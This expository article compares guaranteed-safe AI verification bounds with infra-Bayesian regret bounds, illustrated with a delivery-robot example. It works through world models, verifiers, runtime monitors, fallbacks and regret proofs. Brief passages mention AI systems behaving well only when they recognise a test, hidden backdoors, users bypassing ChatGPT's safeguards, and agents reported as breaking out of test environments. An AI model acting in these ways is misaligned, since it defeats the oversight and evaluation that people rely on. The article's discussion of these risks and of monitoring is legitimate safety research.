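# Guaranteed-safe AI bounds and infra-Bayesian regret bounds compared

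## The two kinds of guarantee and the terms they use

Guaranteed-safe AI and infra-Bayesian learning theory are two research programmes that seek mathematical assurances about how AI systems will behave. In guaranteed-safe AI, an algorithm checks a system against a written safety requirement, inside a mathematical model of the world, and returns a result such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Infra-Bayesian learning theory studies agents that start out ignorant of their surroundings, and its theorems give an upper limit on how much reward such an agent loses by having to learn. Both kinds of bound allow for events that nobody can put a probability on, and hold only under stated assumptions. They differ in what they measure and in where the knowledge behind them comes from.

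### Why testing is not enough

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them, and testing supports some numerical claims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. One may conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is somewhat optimistic, because at 95 per cent confidence the test only rules out failure rates above about three per million miles. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same. If human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, the old figure may no longer apply.

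Testers can also miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. In the extreme case, somebody plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input, and uses cryptography to make it very hard to find. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

In an interview with Will Petillo, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the infra-Bayesian work, raised the related worry that measurements can follow a steady trend right up until behaviour changes completely, and that without a theory nobody sees the change coming. Kosoy does not want to abandon experiments, but argues that because algorithms are mathematical objects, researchers can study them before anyone builds a dangerous version.

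Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because bridge engineers had a theory to apply, while Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, works as well as it does.

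There is also political demand for firmer evidence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps it identifies and cites incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. A proof is one form of independent verification, and unlike most other kinds of safety evidence, an outsider can check it without trusting the developer who supplied it.

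### Where the two programmes come from

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper, gave guaranteed-safe AI its name. A system belongs to this family when a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together yield a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation runs longer. The AI system itself can be built by any method and can remain a black box. The paper traces this three-part structure to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

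Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism. They first presented it as a series of online posts in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, where a later note directs newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. The theory is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to define mathematically what it means to be an agent, a system that has goals, learns models of the world it sits in, and plans with them. Kosoy expects such a definition to let researchers state precisely what an aligned agent would be, and then prove that some algorithm produces one. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as an answer to one obstacle, that the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis a learner can hold. Its basic object comes from imprecise probability, an older field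 that economists also use. Kosoy and Appel connected it to learning agents and made the mathematics more general.

### The terms, with a robot and two routes

A delivery robot makes many trips, taking either route A or route B each time. It earns 1 for a trip without an accident and 0 for a trip with one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or a distribution over actions, for each history of observations and actions. "Always take A" is a policy, and so is "take B until the first accident, then toss a coin before every trip". The *environment* is whatever turns the robot's choices into outcomes. Here it is the traffic, the weather and the state of the pavements, summarized as an accident probability for each route. Learning theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, meaning that an agent chooses repeatedly from the same options and sees the result only of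 the option it took.

The probability of an accident is between 0.001 and 0.002 on route A, and between 0 and 0.01 on route B. It may vary within its range from trip to trip for reasons that nobody models, such as a street market or a new bus timetable, and nobody has grounds for calling one value in the range more likely than another. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty that no single probability describes.

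People treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Kosoy (2024) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox in the master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Subjects usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn below the same bet on the first, and they do the same for black. No single probability of red can explain this, because the expected values of the two bets on the second urn would add up to $100, so they could not both be below $50. If the chance of red can instead be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and subjects value each bet by its worst case, then a bet on either colour is worth $40 from the second urn and $50 from the first.

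The range from 0.4 to 0.6 is a simple *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions used when too little is known to justify a single distribution. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it includes its boundary. These conditions are not substantive restrictions, because adding the mixtures and the boundary to a set does not change the worst case.

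On AXRP, Filan asked Kosoy why the agent should not just average over the set and use ordinary probability. Kosoy answered with the example of an infinite string of bits and a hypothesis that fixes every second bit at zero and doesn't restrict the rest. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that fits this hypothesis. Averaging those distributions gives a single distribution, which must assign definite odds to the unrestricted bits too. If a process too complex for the agent to compute generates those bits, the odds will be wrong, and the usual theorems about Bayesian learning no longer apply. With the credal set, the agent doesn't have to assign definite odds to the bits it cannot predict.

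An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a partial description, or *law*, that restricts the environment to a credal set after each action. In an example from Kosoy's thesis, an agent sets a town's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but how these divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The agent can learn the total without having to predict the split, which the law leaves open.

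In guaranteed-safe AI, too, a world model may return a set of distributions; the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues names credal sets as one case. They cite earlier work by Kosoy, among others, for models of this kind. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) in turn refers readers to Dalrymple for situations in which ordinary probabilities are not enough.

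The *worst-case value* of an action or policy is its expected reward when the least favourable distribution in the credal set applies. For the robot the figures per trip are:

| Route | Accident probability | Expected reward | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.998 |
| B | 0 to 0.01 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.99 |

An agent that maximises worst-case value takes route A. The drawback of this rule is that the agent avoids route B even though it may be perfectly safe. The calculation has the same form as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst permitted distribution, but as Kosoy's thesis notes, this opponent is only a way to represent caution, and the robot need not face a real one.

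*Regret* is how far an agent's total reward falls short of a stated benchmark over a given number of rounds. In ordinary bandit theory, the benchmark is usually what the best option would have earned. *Infra-Bayesian regret* uses the best worst-case value attainable by an agent that knows the true law, which is 998 over 1,000 trips. Suppose a robot that does not know the ranges spends 100 of those trips on route B, and both routes are at their worst throughout. It expects to earn 900 × 0.998 + 100 × 0.99 = 997.2, so its regret is 0.8. The benchmark is modest, because it would still be 998 if route B never had an accident, even though a robot that knew this could earn 1,000. Kosoy's thesis calls this a weaker notion of regret and accepts it in order to assume less about the environment.

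The last term is *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Much of learning theory relies on it. Kosoy and Pathak consider it a strong assumption in any setting, and especially doubtful when several agents learn about one another. If Alice's hypotheses include an exact model of Bob, and Bob's include one of Alice, each has to contain a full model of something at least as complicated as itself. Infra-Bayesian theory relies on a weaker assumption, that one of the learner's laws is true, though it may not describe the environment completely.

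### How the 2024 paper places learning theory

In their survey of related work, Dalrymple and colleagues discuss computational learning theory, the wider field to which regret bounds belong. They acknowledge that it too derives formal guarantees for AI systems, but they say it typically concerns narrow performance metrics, whereas they also want specifications that give strong safety assurances for advanced systems in open-ended environments.

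The passage describes the field's habits fairly, but it does not argue that learning theory could do nothing else, and it does not discuss infra-Bayesianism. The difference between reward and safety can also be small. The robot's reward counts accident-free trips, so it is already a crude measure of safety. However, the published infra-Bayesian regret bounds in Kosoy's thesis and in the paper with Pathak are for bandit problems, which are much simpler than the open-ended settings that both programmes aim to address.

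### Given ranges and discovered ranges

A verifier receives the two ranges as part of its world model. Suppose the specification requires each trip to be accident-free with probability at least 0.995. The verifier can then approve "always take A" and reject "always take B" before the robot leaves the depot. Its calculation would not reveal an error in the range given for route A.

A learner starts with a class of laws, each of which gives a range of accident probabilities for each route. It doesn't know which ranges are correct, so it must work out from its own trips which route to prefer. This takes many trips when accidents are rare. Even at its worst, route B produces only one accident per hundred trips on average, and a single accident in a hundred trips is weak evidence that the probability is 0.01 rather than 0.002. The learner will get some of its information about route B by having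 accidents there.

Given and discovered knowledge can overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to supply many world models, because people cannot write accurate ones by hand for something like an economy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that refine a model through experience while keeping it in a form that a verifier can analyse. The basic cases still differ enough to treat separately, but the same four questions apply to each bound: what it guarantees, under what assumptions, which failures it excludes, and what resources it requires.

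## How a world model, a specification and a verifier yield a safety bound

A guaranteed-safe bound comes from calculating how a policy behaves inside a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues formally set out the calculation's inputs and output in Definition B.1, in an appendix to their 2024 paper. The delivery robot is simple enough to illustrate this definition with actual numbers.

### Definition B.1, with the robot's numbers

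The definition uses a set Act of actions, a set S of world states and a set O of observations. For the robot, the actions are the two routes, and an observation is either "accident" or "no accident". One world state is enough, since this model keeps no record of earlier trips.

A *policy* is a function π: (O × Act)∗ × O → Δ(Act) that maps the history so far, ending with the latest observation, to a probability distribution over actions. The star means a sequence of any length.

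A *world model* is a function m: S × Act → P(Δ(O × S)), where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. For each state and action, it returns a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state. For route A, the set contains every distribution that gives an accident a probability between 0.001 and 0.002. An ordinary probabilistic model is the special case in which every set has a single member.

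Because m assigns a separate set to each state-action pair, the worst case for one pair doesn't restrict the worst case for another. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) calls this property (s,a)-rectangularity. It makes worst cases easier to compute but can make the bound too cautious. For example, if a street market always obstructs one of the robot's two routes but never both, separate ranges for the routes cannot rule out both being obstructed.

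A *safety specification* is a function ψ: Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. (The paper prints φ for ψ at one point, apparently a typo.) Since ψ scores a policy against the whole model, whoever writes it must decide how to treat the model's sets of distributions. The cautious choice is to use the worst case. For the robot, let ψ(π, m) be the lowest probability that the model allows of completing 100 trips without an accident.

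Dalrymple and colleagues put an upper limit on the score so that a system can satisfy a specification completely and then have no incentive to keep seeking a higher score. A specification can be a bounded reward function, but it can also be a requirement that rewards usually cannot express. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the example of a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

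A *verifier* is an algorithm V: Π × M → P([0, 1]) that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of numbers because it may only be able to narrow the score to a range. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in some *permissible set*. If the robot's operator requires at least an 80 per cent chance of 100 accident-free trips, every number the verifier returns must be 0.8 or more. The mathematics does not supply this threshold, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle by collective deliberation.

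Under the policy "always take A", each trip is accident-free with probability at least 0.998, whatever happened on earlier trips. The probability that all 100 trips are accident-free is therefore at least 0.998^100, or about 0.819, so the probability of at least one accident is at most about 18.1 per cent. The verifier approves this policy. For "always take B", the same calculation gives an upper bound of 63.4 per cent, so the verifier rejects it.

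The multiplication is valid if the floor of 0.998 holds after every possible history, even if the trips are not independent. The resulting 18.1 per cent is an upper bound on the chance of an accident on route A. If the accident probability on each trip stayed at the bottom of its range, that chance would be 9.5 per cent.

### Which way the estimates should nest

Some verifiers never finish but keep improving their estimates. For these, a footnote to the definition adds a running time t and requires that V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′. As printed, every later set contains all the earlier ones, so the verifier can add candidate scores but never eliminate any. This conflicts with the footnote's description of the estimates as "increasingly accurate". For example, a verifier that began with the whole interval from 0 to 1, having established nothing, could never narrow it.

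The condition makes sense if it is reversed, so that each later set is contained in the earlier ones. Once every remaining candidate is above 0.8, further computation cannot bring back a lower one, so an approval is final. Under the condition as printed, a longer run could overturn an approval.

Reversing the condition leaves a smaller problem, because the condition can still exclude estimates that converge only in the limit, which the main text of the paper explicitly allows. Suppose a verifier simulates the robot's trips and reports a running average, first 0.81 and later 0.82. Neither single-number set contains the other, so this verifier fails the condition in both directions. If closed sets do shrink towards the true score, each of them must already contain it, so the verifier has a valid bound whenever it stops. The corrected footnote therefore describes verifiers that produce valid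 bounds throughout, and estimates that are right only in the limit would need a separate clause.

### Proofs, bounds and estimates

The strongest result a verifier can return is a proof that no violation is possible within the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and a bouncing ball shows how much the assumptions matter. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a logic whose formulas have the form "if P holds at the start, then Q holds after every possible run". One would like to prove that a ball released at height H always stays between the ground and H. As it stands, this is false, because someone might throw the ball upwards or use a ball that gains speed at each bounce. The formula becomes provable once it states that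 the initial velocity is zero, that gravity pulls downwards and that the ball keeps exactly its speed when it bounces. (Slightly weaker assumptions would also do.)

No such proof exists for the robot, because its model allows accidents on both routes. The robot can still have a *sound upper bound*, which is a number that the true probability of an accident within the model cannot exceed. The figure of 18.1 per cent is one such bound. A sound bound may be far above the true probability.

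The weakest result is an estimate that approaches the right answer as computation continues, with no indication of how close it is. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives an example in which two widely used verification programs, PRISM and Storm, compute the probability of reaching a particular state in a small model. With the precision set to one millionth, both programs returned 0.7248, but the correct answer is 0.75.

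The programs were using *value iteration*, which computes the probability of reaching the state within one step, then two, then three, and stops when the probability hardly changes. Here they stopped while it was still rising very slowly. Because the computed probability approaches the true one from below, 0.7248 is a valid lower bound. The error is cautious if the state is a safe destination, but understates the danger if the state is a collision.

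Interval iteration avoids the problem by running two calculations, one rising from 0 and the other falling from 1. The true probability always lies between them, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, this took about 300,000 rounds. Each interval lies inside the previous one, a condition that Definition B.1 should have included.

A sound method can still give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with *certificates*, short pieces of evidence that a much simpler program can check. The certificates are for Markov decision processes, models in which each action in each state leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Each certificate assigns a number to every state, and the checker confirms that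 the numbers are consistent from one step to the next. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a formally verified checker.

The same idea works for the robot. Let x(j) be a proposed limit on the probability of an accident in the next j trips on route A, with x(0) = 0. An accident happens either on the next trip, with probability 0.002, or, if that trip is safe, on one of the remaining j − 1. The list is therefore valid if 0.002 + 0.998 × x(j − 1) ≤ x(j) for every j from 1 to 100. Both x(j) = 0.002 × j and x(j) = 1 − 0.998^j meet this condition. For 100 trips, the first certifies a limit of 20 per cent and the second 18.1 per cent. Anyone can check either list with a pocket calculator, without trusting the verifier or knowing how it found the list.

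This is why guaranteed-safe AI can use powerful, untrusted AI systems to search for proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann observes that trust then rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit.

### The levels

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded. The scales are separate, so a 4 on one is not equivalent to a 4 on another.

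| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by humans | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
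| 3 | Probabilistic causal models fully audited by human experts | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests built from randomised templates |
| 4 | Models formally verified against physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by humans | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
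| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that converges in the limit |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with a targeted search for failures |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with a known error after finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for humans to read |

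Level 4 for world models requires a proof that the simplified model leaves out nothing that the underlying physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues say that models built by hand would reach level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because the robot's two ranges were written by hand without being derived from physics, and level 3 describes them better. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling a sensor much more rigorously than the pedestrians it detects.

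The robot's specification is at level 3, because it covers one property that is easy to express. Specifying a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. For example, it is hard to define formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but much easier to specify that a car must not hit one.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Verifiers at levels 1 to 5 search for failures but may miss them. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would eventually cover every case, but when it stops, there is no way to tell how much it has missed. Suppose a policy causes a disaster in one simulated run in a million. After 10,000 runs, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has ended in disaster, in which case the verifier estimates the risk as zero. A level 8 verifier would add an error bound to that estimate. If the runs are independent,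 10,000 without a disaster give an upper bound on the risk of about three in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A level 9 verifier needs no allowance for sampling error.

Level 10 adds a proof that people can follow. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no human could read.

The British programme set a slightly lower standard. Dalrymple reports that it widened its scope in 2024 to levels 7 to 9, which admits estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. Adversarial training matters when a model contains Knightian uncertainty, because there is then no single distribution from which to draw simulated runs, and the verifier has to search for the least favourable one. If it misses that distribution, it may underestimate the risk. A level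 7 verifier can satisfy the 2024 paper's broad definition of guaranteed-safe AI, but it does not provide what that paper calls a strong guarantee.

### When the model may be wrong

The argument so far applies only within the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple correction in a footnote. If a policy provably satisfies its specification over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

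The model is right at step 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. If it has been right at every step so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities gives at least a (1 − ε)^n chance that the model is right at all n steps, in which case the proof applies. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90.5 per cent for 100 steps and 36.8 per cent for 1,000. To keep it at 90 per cent over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.0001.

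The derivation requires ε to limit the probability of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. An average error rate is not enough. Suppose the city will close route A for exactly one of the next 1,000 trips, with each trip equally likely to be affected, and the model doesn't include closures. The model has a 0.001 probability of being wrong on any given trip, but it is certain to be wrong once, so the correct bound is zero instead of 36.8 per cent. If one knows only the separate probability for each step, the safe formula is 1 − nε, which gives 90 per cent for 100 steps and zero for 1,000.

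The limit must also hold in the situations that this particular policy leads to. A model may be accurate for ordinary driving but poor for the odd manoeuvres that a powerful optimiser finds because they score well in the model. The value of ε also depends on what counts as a step. If a trip involves thousands of steering decisions, an error rate of 0.001 per trip is far better than 0.001 per decision.

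Error is harder to define when the model predicts probabilities, because a single trip without an accident does not show whether a forecast of 0.002 was right. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) provides a suitable definition. (Abate also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper.) Roughly, two processes are ε-close if, at every step, each can match the other's moves with moves to similar states, except for a probability of at most ε. Bian and Abate prove that the probability of any event within k steps then differs between the two processes by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) confirms that no smaller bound holds in general.

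If reality is 0.001-close to some process that the robot's model allows, the upper bound on the chance of an accident in 100 trips rises by about 9.5 percentage points, from 18.1 per cent to 27.7 per cent (each figure is rounded separately). In a case this simple, raising the worst accident probability per trip from 0.002 to 0.003 instead gives a slightly tighter bound of 26.0 per cent.

The exact definition of "close" matters. Bian and Abate show that under a weaker definition used by other researchers, for any ε above zero, two processes can count as ε-close even though, after two steps, one is certain to reach a state that the other cannot. Their example uses a long chain of states, each almost the same as the next, like pavements ranging from dry to icy in a thousand tiny stages. The weaker definition puts the whole chain into one group and requires only that both processes enter the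 group equally often, so one may always enter at the dry end and the other at the icy end.

Bian and Abate also test their result on a model of the weather at a holiday resort. A simplified version puts the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three at 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact value is 0.3658. They could calculate ε because they had the detailed model that they simplified. Nobody has a corresponding description of the real world, so ε there has to come from evidence or judgement. Whether anyone can make it small enough depends on how accurate models can be.

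### Monitors, fallbacks and short deployments

Developers can also limit the damage from a wrong model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if observations suggest that the model is inaccurate. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Dalrymple describes a backup policy that performs its task less well but carries stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. The AI proposes actions, but keeps control only while monitoring shows that the conditions for safety still hold.

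Platzer describes a tool, ModelPlex, that automatically generates such monitors from the verified model, with a proof that they are correct. The monitors check whether the real system's behaviour still fits the model, as the safety proof assumes it does. The proof can then cover a system with a learning component without anyone verifying that component.

A backup plan has to be available when the monitor detects a fault. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) achieves this by computing a normal plan and an emergency plan at every step and requiring both to begin with the same action. If the monitor detects a fault in the system's perception one step later, the system has already taken the first action of a workable emergency plan and carries on with the rest. This guarantees recovery as long as the monitor does not miss the fault.

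The bound itself can account for these measures. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that the probability of a violation is at most η + α(1) + … + α(T). Here η limits the risk of a failure in the design-stage safety certificate, which includes the fallback, and α(t) limits the risk that the check on actions fails at step t. If η is 1 per cent and each α is 0.01 per cent, the bound for 100 steps is 2 per cent. The bound holds however the AI system generates its proposed actions, but it assumes, among other things, that no action can bypass the check.

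For the robot, suppose that ε is 0.001, that the monitor detects 90 per cent of model errors in time, and that the fallback handles 99 per cent of those safely. The probability of an error that is not handled safely is then 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109 per trip. The chance of completing 1,000 trips without one rises from 36.8 to 89.7 per cent. However, the 90 and 99 per cent figures are also assumptions and need their own evidence.

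Some errors are also hard for a monitor to detect. A blocked pavement is obvious at once, but if the accident probability on route A is 0.01 instead of 0.002, the only sign is a somewhat higher number of accidents. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 trips pass without any. The monitor therefore gets good evidence that the range is wrong only after accidents have happened.

The last measure is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes verification easier, because the verifier has fewer steps to consider, and raises the percentage in each guarantee, but it does not reduce the total risk by itself. Ten approvals for 100 trips each, at 90.5 per cent, give the same 36.8 per cent overall as a single approval for 1,000 trips. The risk can fall if people use the latest observations to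 correct the model between approvals, because ε can then be smaller for the next 100 trips than it was for the last 100.

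## How infra-Bayesian learning theory yields a regret bound

A regret bound is a theorem about a learning algorithm that holds for every law in a stated class, whereas a verifier bounds the behaviour of one policy inside one model. Proving a regret bound therefore does not require knowing which law is true. The proofs treat learning as a game in which an adversary decides everything that the true law leaves open.

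### The game and the benchmark

Kosoy and Pathak give a compact definition of this game, the *robust bandit*. It has a set X of actions, a set D of possible outcomes, a class H of laws, and a reward r(x, y) for each action x and outcome y. A law h assigns to every action x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows all of this. Before play starts, the adversary picks the true law h* from the class and keeps it secret. Each round t then has four steps:

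1. The learner picks an action xₜ.
2. The adversary picks a distribution Pₜ from the credal set h*(xₜ).
3. Chance draws an outcome yₜ from Pₜ, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(xₜ, yₜ).

For the delivery robot, the adversary sets the accident probability after the robot has chosen a route. The adversary can pick any value in that route's range, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

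Let v_h(x) be the worst-case value of action x under law h. The best of these values over all actions is V_h, and V* is this number for the true law. Regret over T rounds is

R_T = T·V* − E[total reward].

With the robot's usual ranges, V* is 0.998, which route A secures.

This formula gives the regret against one adversary. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) takes the maximum regret over all environments that obey the law, and a useful bound has to limit that maximum. The maximum regret can never be negative, because an adversary that always picks the least favourable distribution holds every learner to at most V* per round.

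Regret can be negative in a more favorable environment. If route B never has an accident, a robot that always takes it has a regret of −2,000 after a million trips. Negative regret does not necessarily mean that the robot has learned anything. A robot that always takes route A has a regret of −1,000 if the accident probability there happens to stay at 0.001.

Several laws can be true of the same environment, since a vague description and a precise one may both be correct. The bound then holds for each true law. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every law in the class must therefore do at least about as well as the highest benchmark among the true laws.

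### Acting on the most favourable law

Suppose the robot's class contains two laws. The *loose law* consists of the usual two ranges, so its best worst-case value is 0.998, which route A achieves. The *tight law* differs only in its range for the accident probability on route B, which is 0 to 0.0005. This raises the best worst-case value to 0.9995, which route B achieves.

A common strategy is to keep every law that fits the data so far, find the one with the highest value, and take the action that is best under that law. Learning theorists call this *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The learner is optimistic only about which law is true, and still judges each law by its worst case.

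The robot therefore starts with route B. If accidents there stay at or below 0.0005 per trip, it earns at least 0.9995 per trip, and no law in the class has a higher benchmark. If accidents are more frequent, the robot eventually has enough data to reject the tight law and switches to route A. At a rate of 0.01, for instance, it should expect ten accidents in 1,000 trips, compared with at most 0.5 under the tight law. If it takes 1,000 trips to find this out, it incurs 8 units of regret, because the benchmark already includes two accidents.

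A robot that acted on the less favourable law would take route A from the start and never collect evidence about route B. If the tight law were true, it could lose 0.0015 per trip, or 1,500 over a million trips.

The adversary can also mislead the robot by making route B look safe at first. Suppose that route B has no accidents for 100,000 trips and then one per hundred, so that only the loose law is true. About 5,300 more trips pass before the average on route B rises above 0.0005. By then the robot has had about 53 accidents, but the benchmark for the loose law allows about 210. The robot's regret is therefore about −158, because the safe trips that delayed the discovery also count towards its reward.

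To bound total regret, one must prove that such discoveries add only a limited amount of regret in total. The argument is simplest without randomness. Suppose Z numbers describe each law, and an outcome fits a law exactly when those numbers satisfy certain linear equations, which depend on the action and the outcome. The true law always fits, so the learner never discards it, and the most favourable remaining law has a value of at least V*. If the reward reaches that law's value, the round adds no regret.

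If the reward falls short, the chosen law does not allow the outcome, because the law's value is the lowest reward among the outcomes it allows for that action. The learner therefore has an equation that the true law satisfies and the chosen law does not. Keeping only the laws that satisfy this equation lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one, which can happen at most Z times. With ten unknown numbers, at most ten rounds in a million fall short of V*, even if there are infinitely many actions.

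Learning is slower when outcomes are random, because a single unlucky outcome doesn't refute a hypothesis. An average over k rounds typically misses the true mean by about 1/√k, so the learner may need about 1/Δ² rounds to notice a shortfall of Δ per round, and loses about 1/Δ in the meantime. A shortfall much smaller than 1/√T may go unnoticed for all T rounds, but it adds up to less than √T. The total loss is largest, about √T, when the shortfall is just large enough to detect, at Δ = 1/√T. This is why √T appears in so many regret bounds.

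### What a bound of √T would say about the robot

As an illustration, suppose the original ranges apply and a learner's regret is at most √T. Over 1,000,000 trips, its regret is then at most 1,000 units, so the robot's expected earnings are at least 997,000 units and its expected number of accidents is at most 3,000. Always taking route B can lead to a regret of up to 0.008 × 1,000,000 = 8,000 units, so the bound rules out a learner that does this. If both routes are at their worst throughout, the bound also limits the expected number of trips on route B to 125,000.

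Over 1,000 trips, the bound allows about 32 units of regret, while always taking route B gives at most 8. A learner could therefore make the worse choice on every trip and still satisfy the bound. The two quantities both reach 125 at 15,625 trips, where √T = 0.008 × T. Below that number, satisfying the bound does not distinguish a good learner from a robot that always takes route B. At fifty trips a day, the robot needs more than ten months to make 15,625 trips.

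Real bounds also contain constant factors, which can have a large effect on the break-even point. If the bound is 10√T instead of √T, it rises a hundredfold, to 1,562,500 trips.

With only two routes, existing theory gives a bound of this form. In *adversarial bandit* problems, rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. Standard algorithms for these problems have regret, measured against the best fixed action, that grows as √T times the square root of the number of actions. Always taking route A is a fixed action that earns at least 0.998 per trip on average, so a bound against the best fixed action also limits infra-Bayesian regret. Kosoy notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that the new problem is handling cases with too many actions to try each of them.

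### Kosoy's bound for linear laws

In Kosoy's traffic example, an action sets the durations of the red and green phases at each of two intersections, so there are infinitely many possible actions. The usual approach is to assume that the reward depends on the action in some regular way, such as linearly. That may be false here, because drivers might change their habits abruptly once a red light exceeds a certain length. Kosoy assumes instead that the *credal set* depends on the action in a regular way. The adversary can then respond to a small change in the action with a large change in the outcome, as long as the law permits both outcomes.

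The outcome in this example is the number of trips on each of three roads. A law fixes the expected number of trips on one road, but only the expected total for the other two, which lead to the beach and the cinema. The reward is minus the total waiting time. A light that is red for 30 seconds and then green for 30 seconds stops half of the drivers for an average of 15 seconds, so the average wait across all drivers is 7.5 seconds.

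The thesis covers all problems in which a law restricts only the expected outcome and does so through linear equations. The unknown parameters must enter those equations linearly, and the reward must be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too steeply. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case in which each law fixes the expected reward of every action exactly.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), works in cycles. In each cycle, it selects the most favourable remaining law and repeats that law's best action until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set of remaining laws substantially. It then discards the laws that do not fit that average.

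The square-root bound follows from counting the cycles. A cycle of k rounds costs at most about √k, up to a factor that depends on the class of laws, because a larger loss would have shown up in the average sooner and ended the cycle. If K cycles share T rounds, the sum of these square roots is greatest when all the cycles are equally long, and it is then K × √(T/K) = √(KT). Kosoy proves that K is at most about Z², ignoring logarithms, where Z is the dimension of the space of parameters. The cycles therefore contribute Z√T, and the cost of each cycle brings in a second factor of Z along with several others. The full bound is of the order of

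R × (1/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T,

again ignoring logarithms, plus a term that hardly grows with T. W is the number of independent equations that each law imposes, which is two in the traffic example. R and S describe the geometry of the class (and R has nothing to do with the regret R_T).

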